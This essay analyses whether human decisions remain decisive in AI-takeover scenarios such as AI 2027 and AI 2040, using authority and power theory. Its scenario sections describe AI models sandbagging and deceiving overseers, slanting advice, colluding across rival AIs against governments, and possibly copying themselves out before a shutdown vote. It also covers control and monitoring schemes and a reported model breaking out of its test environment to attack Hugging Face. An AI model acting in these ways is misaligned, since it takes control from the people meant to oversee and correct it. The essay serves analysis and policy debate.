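# Whether Human Choices Stay Decisive in Scenarios of Advanced AI

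## What makes a human choice decisive

Researchers who study the future of AI often write scenarios, which are detailed stories of possible futures meant to inform forecasts or plans. CFG's think-tank study *Advanced AI possible futures* gives policy-makers a range of scenarios to test policies against. In 2025, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published a widely read scenario, AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read it.

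Scenarios of advanced AI usually depend on the decisions of a few people, such as a president, the head of an AI company, or a committee that votes on whether to continue. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, depends on a president who offers China a joint system of AI regulation. *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary on the scenario, calls this character a "hypothetical wise statesman president".

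Human decision-makers stay in the story even after the AI has overtaken them. In one ending of AI 2027, an AI is "superhuman at offering advice" by February 2028. The AI sets out three strategies for dealing with China, and the President picks one after talking to his advisers and an oversight committee. By June the two countries are holding a summit where some American delegates wear earpieces and "the AIs steer negotiations on both sides".

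There is a puzzle here, though not necessarily a mistake. A person with a brilliant adviser may still ignore the advice, and then the person's choice counts for a great deal. Or the choice may be a signature on something the adviser has in effect already settled. A reader cannot tell these cases apart from the fact that a president decided something. That takes an account of what it means for a human choice to settle an outcome. (Whether people *ought* to go on settling outcomes is a different question.)

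### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and persuasion. Strategy and persuasion matter most here, because political judgement would change little if a system were far better than every chemist but hopeless at politics.

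An aligned AI pursues the goals that its developers or users intend, so calling an AI "aligned" is incomplete without saying whose goals it pursues. AI 2027 raises this problem when the leaders in its scenario realize how much power they are about to hold: an aligned system will follow human orders, "but which humans? Any orders?" An AI could be perfectly aligned with the head of the company that built it and still do nothing for the company's customers or for voters.

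Influence over outcomes is also different from living well. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales calls the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives "incapacitation", and humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation "disenfranchisement". The concern here is disenfranchisement, which could happen without incapacitation. People might be rich, healthy and busy but have no say in where their society was going.

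### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority that the phrase "in charge" tends to blur. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right.

A constitutional monarch who signs every law is the familiar example of formal approval that isn't decisive. In Britain a bill needs the monarch's agreement to become an Act, and the monarch has the right to refuse, but the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent* treats the agreement as a formality. Queen Anne was the last to refuse, turning down a bill on the Scottish militia in 1708, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*. Walter Bagehot wrote in *The Monarchy (continued)*, a chapter of his Victorian study of the English constitution,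 that the Queen "must sign her own death-warrant" if both Houses sent it up to her.

A right unused for three centuries might still be a real one, held in reserve. A 2008 case in Luxembourg came close to testing this. Grand Duke Henri refused on grounds of conscience to sign a bill legalising euthanasia for the terminally ill. He knew he was defying an elected parliament, and he asked it to strip him of the power to approve laws, as TIME's *Luxembourg's Monarch Steps Back On Euthanasia Bill* reported. Parliament did so by 56 votes to none, with one abstention, according to JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role* (2008). The Grand Duke kept only the task of promulgating laws, or officially publishing what parliament has already passed. The bill went ahead, and a later report was headlined *Luxembourg is to allow euthanasia from 1 April*.

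Belgium had done something similar in 1990 without amending its constitution. King Baudouin would not sign an abortion law, so the government declared him temporarily unable to reign, the ministers signed in his place, and parliament restored him the next day.

In both countries, elected politicians held the real authority. So a gap between formal and real authority does not by itself show that humans have lost control. Whether they have depends on who or what holds the real authority.

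There is also a quieter way to lose it, and this is the one that interested Aghion and Tirole. Their boss, unlike the Grand Duke, can overrule a subordinate and make it stick. She refrains because the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, and a poorly informed boss who overrules is likely to pick something worse. So she approves what she is given, quite rationally, and the subordinate has the real authority. Overload and urgency push her further that way, since both leave her less time to find things out. (Their mathematical model of this comes up in a later section, on the right to refuse advice.)

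### Three tests for a decisive choice

A monarch whom parliament can bypass and a boss who cannot judge what she signs have different problems, and a definition of a decisive choice has to catch both. A choice is decisive, as the term is used here, if it passes three tests:

1. The outcome would differ had the person chosen otherwise.
2. The choice rests on the person's own judgement.
3. The person can later reverse it or choose again.

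*The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, illustrates why the first is needed. Suppose a man stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they all do. Nobody would say he has power over the traffic, because the drivers would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same cars down a side street does have power over them. An observer would see an order followed by obedience in both cases, which differ only in what the drivers would have done without the order.

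Dahl also gives an example that supports requiring a decisive choice to come from the chooser's own judgement. A company president announces new policies, and his top officials comply at once. It turns out that every one of those policies came to him first from the head of the sales department. The president's word changes what the company does, but the head of sales is the better person to ask why the company is heading in that direction.

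How far a choice rests on a person's own judgement is a matter of degree. Nobody decides anything important from personal knowledge alone, and taking good advice is part of judging well. One workable check is whether the person would have noticed if the adviser had left out facts that counted against the advice. The person's own impression of whether they judged for themselves is weak evidence. Bales points out that one way to exercise power over people is to shape their beliefs and preferences to suit oneself. People influenced in this way would presumably feel that the decision was entirely their own.

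Reversibility is the requirement most open to objection, since an irreversible choice can settle more than any other. It is included because a choice can settle an outcome and also end the chooser's influence. A president who gave an AI permanent command of the armed forces, after careful reflection and against all advice, would pass the first two tests but never make another military decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that delegation does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The risk arises if those stop working. "Decisive" is therefore narrower here than in ordinary speech, and a choice that fails only on reversibility may still be the most important one in a scenario.

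### A minister approves a plan

Suppose a health minister approves an AI-drafted plan to close forty small hospitals and build six large ones. The AI also selected which studies, travel times and cost estimates went into her briefing. Once she approves the plan, the state sells the old buildings and the staff find other jobs, so she cannot withdraw her approval.

Whether the outcome would have differed had she refused depends on the people around her. If nobody else can authorise the closures and the forty hospitals would have stayed open, her approval passes the test. If the cabinet would have pushed the plan through within the week despite her refusal, she is in the Grand Duke's position and her approval fails.

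The approval fails, or nearly fails, the test of own judgement. The minister may have read every page and thought hard, but the drafter had picked the material. She could have caught an arithmetic error in it, but she had no way of noticing that a study was missing. The approval also fails the test of reversibility, because there is nothing left to go back to.

So the approval passes one test out of three, and only if her refusal would have held. This is true even if the AI had good intentions, picked the facts fairly and wrote an excellent plan. A senior civil servant who wrote the plan and controlled the briefing would leave her in the same position.

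The minister's approval might pass all three tests if she had a few analysts with their own access to hospital records, and if the state kept the old buildings empty for two years before selling any. The AI would be exactly as capable as before, so how decisive a person's choice is depends partly on the arrangements around that person. There is presumably a limit to this, since hiring more analysts will not help much if the plan is beyond anything they can check. The views that follow differ on how soon that limit arrives.

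### Leverage

The tests give yes-or-no answers, or something near it. Comparing choices calls for a quantity, and the one used here is leverage: how much a given choice changes the probability of an outcome. If a person can choose A or B, then

leverage = P(outcome if the person chooses A) − P(outcome if the person chooses B).

This measure of leverage follows Dahl's measure of the amount of power, but extends it from relations between people to any outcome, including what an AI system does. In Dahl's example, a US president can make a nationwide television appeal for higher taxes. If the president makes the appeal, the Senate votes for the increase with probability 0.4. If not, the probability is 0.1. The leverage of the appeal is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The Senate will probably still reject the increase, but the appeal makes approval four times as likely.

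Leverage is zero when the two probabilities are equal, as with the man on the street corner. It is negative when the choice backfires, for instance if the appeal annoys more senators than it persuades.

The comparison has to hold everything else fixed. If a president appealed on television for a tax increase only when it already had nearly enough votes, tax increases would often follow appeals even if the appeals did nothing, and someone who simply counted cases would wrongly conclude that the appeals had leverage. The problem is worse with scenarios, because nobody can observe both branches of a story about 2028, so any figure for a choice's leverage is an estimate by whoever supplies it.

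It also makes little sense to say that one person has more leverage than another without naming the outcome. Dahl noted that he could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it was impossible to say which of them had more power, because there was no valid way to put the two on a single scale.

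Leverage also does not measure whose judgement went into a decision. If the hospitals close when the minister approves the plan and stay open when she refuses, her leverage over the closures is 1, the maximum, even though she contributed almost nothing to the plan's content.

### Three claims and five views

Arguments about human choice in AI scenarios often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that human choices matter before superintelligence exists, when people decide whether to build it, how fast, and under whose control. The second is that human choices still matter once it exists. The third is that human choices are only a formality, with people continuing to vote and sign documents but no longer holding real authority.

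One can consistently think that human choices matter a great deal before superintelligence and only in form afterwards, so that the early choices have nearly all the influence. Saying both of the same choice at the same moment would be a contradiction. Choices can also be merely formal without superintelligence. Aghion and Tirole remarked in 1997 that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

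A committee vote that halts a dangerous system in 2027 supports the claim that human choices are decisive before superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they stay decisive afterward. To show that they do, a scenario would need something like a president who rejects a superintelligence's advice for his own reasons and gets a different result because of it.

Five views compete over these claims:

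- A few leaders settle the outcome early, through choices they make in the short period around the arrival of superintelligence.
- Governments can slow AI down and keep the decision in human hands, which is what the AI Futures Project recommends in its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and, in the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, to keep the transition reversible.
- People lose influence gradually, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, and no single moment decides it.
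- Obedient AI keeps people in command however capable it becomes, because it acts on the goals they give it.
- Nobody can command a superintelligence, whatever formal authority people keep.

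## First view: a few leaders settle the outcome early

The most detailed case for the first view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story with two endings. In one, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, poverty disappears, medicine cures many diseases and people begin to settle the solar system. The story is the same in both versions until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers.

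### Why the authors expect a short decisive period

This view starts with AI that does AI research. OpenBrain, the story's American company, builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research, and each one helps build the next. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain can run 300,000 copies of its newest system, Agent-4. Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human and works at sixty times human speed. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Six months of legislative hearings would take up half that time.

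Few people can decide anything during that year. According to AI 2027's *Footnotes*, 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials work in the secret part of the project. AI 2027 dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President. The public sees only models that are months out of date.

The period ends when people stop training the AIs. As long as people train the next system, they have some influence over its goals, even if they train it badly. An AI that trains its own successor can pass on its own goals instead. AI 2027 also predicts that people will put superintelligent AIs to work almost everywhere because they are so useful, and one takeaway in its summary is that these AIs' goals "will determine the future". The last human choices with much influence are therefore about which AI to trust with building the next one.

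A critic can dispute either half of this view. If the climb to superintelligence takes twenty years, voters, legislatures and foreign governments will have time to take part, and the few leaders will no longer decide the outcome alone. And if superintelligent AIs have less influence than predicted, human choices made after they arrive will still matter.

### The vote of October 2027

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests Agent-4 had been secretly underperforming. Probes of its internal activity suggest it thinks about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. The evidence isn't conclusive, but a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company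 leaders and government officials.

The worried researchers urge the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because the whole project depends on it and it may be hostile. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes extra safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, which leads to extinction. In the other, two members switch sides, so the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, which leads to prosperity.

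The committee's choice passes the first test, that the outcome would have differed, because the story is written so that its endings diverge at exactly this point. No single member's vote clearly passes it, so if a few leaders settle the outcome here, they do it as a group. With a 6–4 vote, one member switching sides would have produced a tie, and the story has no rule for ties.

The vote also reflects the members' own judgement fairly well. Human researchers argue opposite cases in front of them, so they have a decent chance of learning from one side what the other left out. The members are self-interested, since they would lose a lot of power by slowing down, but their judgement is still their own. A bigger doubt is whether the vote would have happened at all. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming, in which case OpenBrain would have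 carried on.

The committee can slow down and then speed up again a month later, though it would lose some of its lead. But if it continues, its members can reverse that choice only while people can still switch the AI off, a period of about two months in the story.

### After a vote to continue

In November 2027 Agent-4 completes its successor, Agent-5, which it has secretly designed to serve Agent-4's interests. The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy. From here on, the AI shapes much of what its overseers see. China is now three months behind, and its leader, frightened of misalignment, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President they see no reason to stop while they are winning, and he nods.

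That nod is probably the last choice in this ending that could change the outcome much. As late as December, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could still "pull the plug", so a pause might have worked if it had survived Agent-5's lobbying. For a few weeks, the President could also have changed his mind. His judgement is the weak point, because he relies on company leaders who themselves rely on Agent-5.

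By December, cabinet members, leading members of Congress and military commanders can consult Agent-5 directly, and most people with access talk to it for hours every day. Officials who follow its advice fail the test of using their own judgement, because Agent-5 slants the advice towards its own goals. Rivals who use the AI outperform the few officials who refuse its advice, so those few lose influence without changing the overall result.

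Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because important people already believe it is trustworthy, China gives them a reason to hurry, and they have many other things to worry about.

Looking back from later in the story, the authors judge that people probably lost "any plausible chance of exercising control" over their future at the end of December 2027. Nobody in the story notices. The economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. The claim is mainly that, from January onwards, people can no longer take back what they have handed over.

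The leaders keep their formal authority for two more years. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always grant it. American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop once Agent-5 convinces them that China is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two governments agree, unaware that both AIs are misaligned and have made the real bargain with each other.

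After that, people realize that they are obsolete. Some live on a luxurious basic income, and others, including leaders and managers, perform "a charade of doing their job". Early in 2030 Consensus-1 asks for and gets permission to build in areas where people live, and a few months later it kills them.

These late approvals fail all three tests. By 2029 the AIs could have overpowered anyone who resisted, so a refusal would have changed little. Lifland told AXRP that humans in this position might be "technically supposed to approve things" but have little power. The ending closes with a grotesque version of the same arrangement, in which the AI keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures in office-like rooms, where they look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything.

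### After a vote to slow down

People play a larger part in the other ending. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a weaker system that reasons in readable English. The shutdown passes the three tests about as well as any choice in the story. It changes which AI builds the next one, human experts obtained the evidence for it despite the AI's resistance, and OpenBrain could switch Agent-4 back on.

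By February 2028 a successor called Safer-3 beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It lays out three strategies for dealing with China: do nothing and fall behind, race for a crushing advantage, or make a deal. The President chooses the race, although Safer-3's description of the options, if anything, favours the deal. Safer-3 also predicts that more room for caution would lower the risk of losing control of later AIs.

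This comes close to showing that human choices stay decisive, since the President goes against the leaning of an adviser much cleverer than he is. But the two countries have a deal by July anyway. His choice presumably improves America's terms, because the stronger side gets the larger share, but it doesn't decide whether there is a deal. His judgement is partly his own, although he picks from a list that the AI wrote. The choice also turns out to be reversible.

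A decision that gets far less space in the story has a greater effect on the outcome. In April 2028 OpenBrain goes ahead with Safer-4, a superintelligent AI, because DeepCent is close behind. Some of the researchers beg for more time. The evidence that Safer-4 is aligned looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it and the people making the decision can't properly check it. If it is wrong, nobody will find out until it is too late to try again. The decision turns out well because Safer-4 really is aligned, which nobody at OpenBrain could know at the time.

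At the June summit, AIs steer the negotiations on both sides and the delegates contribute little judgement. The American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, China's AI, is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can inspect the model. The Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and decline, and this human decision does matter. In a sense they decide for themselves, but DeepCent-2 has spent months giving them evidence that it is trustworthy, and in 2030 it helps to overthrow them.

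In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. The two AIs divide the resources of space between them and write a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments approve, although the AIs worked out the terms and Beijing has been deceived about them. Neither government can withdraw, because the treaty installs new AIs whose duty to enforce it overrides any later order or retraining.

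People still have one important choice after superintelligence arrives, which is who commands it. The Oversight Committee, which controls Safer-4, now has ten to twenty members, all executives and officials, including the President. Before the 2028 election, enough members vote to give both candidates roughly equal help from the AI to keep the contest mostly fair, but they could have voted the other way. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the committee must eventually either surrender its power to democratic institutions or use the AI to subvert them, and they find both futures plausible. In this scenario, a few leaders would settle the outcome after superintelligence arrives, provided the AI obeys them.

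### Does the story overstate the human role?

A reader might suspect that AI 2027 gives people the deciding parts because a story needs characters with something to decide. For the vote itself, the suspicion is partly justified. The race ending was written first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. A more hopeful branch was then written from roughly the same premises. The two branches had to split somewhere, and a close vote was a convenient place.

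Lifland gave other reasons on AXRP for writing two endings. The team wanted to see what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. These are good reasons, but they aren't evidence that the real outcome would depend on one meeting.

The charge mostly fails for the rest of the story. Officials are accepting whatever the AIs propose within a few months of the vote in the race ending, and by the following summer in the slowdown ending. The scenario plainly presents this as a loss of power. It therefore supports the claim that human choices matter before superintelligence, as far as a forecast can support any claim, and its race ending shows the same kind of choice becoming a formality. The slowdown ending is more mixed because the committee does control the AI, even as it understands less of what the AI is doing.

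### What the authors recommend, and their later dates

The slowdown ending is no recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as the likeliest way for humans to stay in control from the same difficult starting point. They think that voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they reject many of the other choices in both endings. They call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people might "muddle through" and deny that it is a plan anyone should aim for. (They published an actual plan later, as AI 2040.)

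The year in the title was not a firm prediction either. When the scenario came out, its authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, and 2027 was closer to their single most likely year. They have since moved their estimates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

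*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, AI would reach that coding milestone in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. These forecasts of when the decisive period will come assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that nobody, including governments, uses that period to slow it.

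In the scenario, China merges its AI companies and commits fully to the race, but by mid-2026 it had apparently done neither. The project also cited an estimate that Chinese models were about four months behind, and suspected that the true gap was larger. The argument for voting to continue with Agent-4 depends heavily on a gap of two months, so a real committee with a longer lead might find it easier to stop.

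### How much luck the good ending needs

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, shares the alarm in *AI 2027* but not its limited hope. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking only for himself, he calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

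Several of the miracles come after the vote. Harms doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since leaders used to managing people tend to ask for better oversight when they need a different kind of mind. He expects any country that stops and rolls back its models to fall behind at once. If both countries paused, enthusiasts would carry the models elsewhere and start again, so he thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work. He also can't see what would keep American politics stable through all this, and he finds the fair election of 2028 hard to believe.

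He also objects that the committee's vote would change very little, whichever way it went. He argues that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027, so it will know that a committee might shut it down and will copy itself out of its datacentres before the vote.

AI 2027 addresses this in a note, which says that the risk of someone noticing an escape would probably outweigh the benefits for the AI, but also lists reasons why this might be wrong. A reply in the discussion under the MIRI post adds that people would crack down much harder on an AI caught escaping than on one caught lying about its research, and that an escaped Agent-4 would have to compete without OpenBrain's computers. That seems a reasonable answer for a cautious AI that expects to win by waiting, but it is less convincing for one that expects to lose the vote.

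Lifland more or less agrees with Harms about luck. When AXRP asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the good ending, he said yes. The team had tried for a while to write a version in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This is a substantial concession because it means a vote to slow down gives humanity only a chance of a good outcome.

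The concession affects the vote's leverage. Suppose, with invented figures, that people keep control of the future with probability 0.5 if the committee slows down and 0.05 if it continues. The vote's leverage is the difference, 0.45. If Harms is right about the miracles, the probability after slowing down might be only 0.1, which would reduce the leverage to 0.05. The vote would still be worth winning, but it would no longer decide between extinction and prosperity.

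Harms also objects that the scenario puts a single company in front. He sees OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as close together, in which case one company's decision to slow down may only change which company builds the dangerous system. In a comment under the MIRI post, one of the scenario's authors conceded that the race looked closer than he had realized, though he still thought a lead of a couple of months was a reasonable guess for later. The slowdown ending deals with this problem by having the President shut down the trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, so the good outcome depends on another bold human decision.

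### Whether everyone else stays weak

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the idea that a single choice could matter so much. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. Because the scenario also has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, he argues that people with such technology should be harder to kill than it assumes.

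Buterin works through the bioweapon as an example. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Telling infected people at once that they need to isolate might cut it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these measures might cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. Defences that made an attack only partly fail could still deter it, because a partial failure would be dangerous for the attacker. Buterin admits that nobody could install all this quickly in the world of 2025. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings.

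He similarly argues that a person facing a superintelligent persuader should have a slightly weaker AI working for them. On a short timeline, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have such a helper. They would then do better on the test of own judgement, since an independent adviser could point out what the main one had left out.

The scenario contains a partial answer. Its second-strongest AI, the Chinese one, is also powerful, but it and Agent-5 agree to support each other against the humans, and a rival AI protects people only if it is on their side. Lifland also told AXRP that once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them, he regards the outcome as overdetermined. The scenario uses a bioweapon because it had to include some method of killing, but blocking that method with good air filters wouldn't save people who had already given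 the AI their armies.

Buterin accepts that his defences fail if one AI controls local security forces, can hack every other system, or dominates what people read and hear. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone still has a capable AI that is loyal to them by the time the leading one turns hostile. If many people do, more ordinary and widely shared choices also matter, such as who runs the police's software and whether public buildings get better ventilation. The first view would then underestimate how many people settle the outcome. If nobody does, the few leaders who choose which AI to trust are as important as they are in the scenario.

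### Who decided in late 2026

By late 2026, real companies faced a milder version of OpenBrain's problem. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. These models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so the dispute falls in the period when, on the first view, human choices matter most.

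Company executives had the power to decide, whereas the fictional committee has government members, a formal vote and a public that knows what is at stake. Mills describes debates inside the companies, and employees who feared their executives would put profits ahead of safety. The case resembles the scenario in the role of insiders talking to the press. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

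OpenBrain's committee also faces a different choice from whether to release a model to the public. It votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 *inside the company*, where Agent-4 is building its successor, and a ban on public release would not have stopped that work. Anthropic and OpenAI had both withheld models from release but went on using them. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a math problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Unreleased models were also behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

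## Second view: governments can slow AI and keep the decision

Executives at those companies decide how far to go, and each company has rivals who might not wait. On the second view, governments can take over that decision and give themselves years to make it. *AI 2040: Plan A* makes the fullest case for this. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

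In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo describes five options for an American president in 2028 or 2029. The president can let the companies race (Plan D), spend a few months of America's lead on safety (Plan C), do that while also sabotaging Chinese AI (Plan B), or shut development down (Plan S). Plan A is a deal with China under which AI keeps improving, but slowly enough for people to solve problems as they come up. The authors don't insist that Plan A is the best of the five, and one of them told a critic that Plan S "might even be better".

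### From the deal to the handover

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this, at its simplest, as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate AI together, so neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and pull ahead. In the story, China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a forced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the terms are meant to work even if both sides cheat as much as they can.

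The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories can make them, and most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

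The missing chips limit how long the deal can safely last, because a country could use them to train a dangerous AI in secret. The authors think this would take more than a decade. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why it would take so long, when the open projects were about a year from superintelligence at the start of the deal. An author answered that the secret project would have computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the world would have the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. The secret project would therefore have about one two-hundredth of the open projects' computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving America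 unambiguous evidence.

Treaties also expire or collapse. The last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the AI deal collapsed, America and China would have far more chips than when they signed it, so a new race would go faster than the one they had stopped. The proposal would therefore give each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres. America might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's homeland.

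While the deal holds, the two governments raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. Companies still train and sell AIs, but they have to publish their research. In the mid-2030s the governments stop at AIs about as good as top human experts in nearly every profession, and set enormous numbers of them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very sure the AIs are aligned, they hand over what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. People keep the "policy layer", which covers ordinary governing.

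### Why so much depends on the pause

In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, people approve a superintelligence on evidence they can't properly check. The pause is meant to prevent that. While AI stays at the level of top human experts, human decisions have a fair chance of passing all three tests.

A refusal changes the outcome only if people can enforce it. For this, *Introducing Plan A* relies on control, which means keeping AIs where they can't do serious harm even if they want to. The data centres would have connections so slow that copying an AI out over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the AIs did and report anything suspicious to human monitors. It concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

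People could also change their minds. Kokotajlo expects that they would need to pause several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. If alignment remained unsolved, they could extend a pause indefinitely.

Officials would find it harder to use their own judgement. Politicians have always depended on experts who know more than they do, and they cope partly by asking other experts. They could still do this in the 2030s, because many companies in many countries would have similar AIs, and developers would keep the AIs' reasoning readable. But Kokotajlo imagines a billion expert AIs working on alignment research and thinking a hundred times faster than people do, and officials could check only a tiny sample of that work. They might still judge a few large questions for themselves, such as whether to raise the permitted level, if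 they heard experts who disagreed debate them.

Changing course would also do more economic damage every year. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so switching off the AIs would stop most of the economy. One commenter asked whether people had already lost their influence in 2031.

Another commenter couldn't take the pause seriously. The commenter didn't believe that people would still have a choice after ten years with millions of human-level AIs and all research public, and compared the scenario to science fiction that delays the takeover to make room for "human-level plot twists". An author replied that they must disagree about either whether control works up to about the level of top experts or whether alignment then takes only a couple of years. The pause would last longer if alignment took longer, and governments would have to pause at a lower level of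 capability if control failed earlier. In a similar exchange in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a sceptic was asked who would build superintelligence, since all research on legal chips would be public and tightly regulated.

These answers are reasonable, but they require people to find the right level to stop at before they pass it. The Hugging Face hack suggests that this level might be lower than the authors hope. During a very hard hacking test at OpenAI, a model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment. It then attacked Hugging Face, where it expected to find the test's answers. The data centres in Plan A would presumably be much harder to leave, and their builders would have years to prepare. Still, OpenAI had meant to contain its model, and it was Hugging Face that noticed the attack and told OpenAI.

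### Who interprets the warnings

One commenter quotes the proposal's target for chips as 99.99 per cent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 per cent of the computing power. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the people who interpret the results. Someone has to decide whether a gap in the chip count is a clerical error or the start of a secret project, and whether a company's safety argument is sound or wishful. In several of the failures described in the proposal itself, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a risky system because they badly want their own project to succeed. The threat of losing data centres deters deliberate cheating, but it doesn't prevent an official from misreading a warning in good faith.

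A commenter on the announcement imagined how an American regulator might experience this. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on making its AI smoother to use, and academics email the regulator to say that the AI also seems smarter. The agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that a data centre in the ocean will harm fish. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, two American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests provide some evidence that AIs trained this way scheme more. It takes the agency another month to reach the President, who is busy with a war and a speech about the data centre's threat to fish.

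The commenter doubted that governments could slow research by more than a factor of two in this way, and preferred that they dismantle the factories that make the chips. An author agreed that dismantling them might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project would matter more if nobody else had many chips.

In AI 2040, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban, because testing an AI before release proves little if it can pick up new abilities afterwards. The US President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to ban the technique if America does too.

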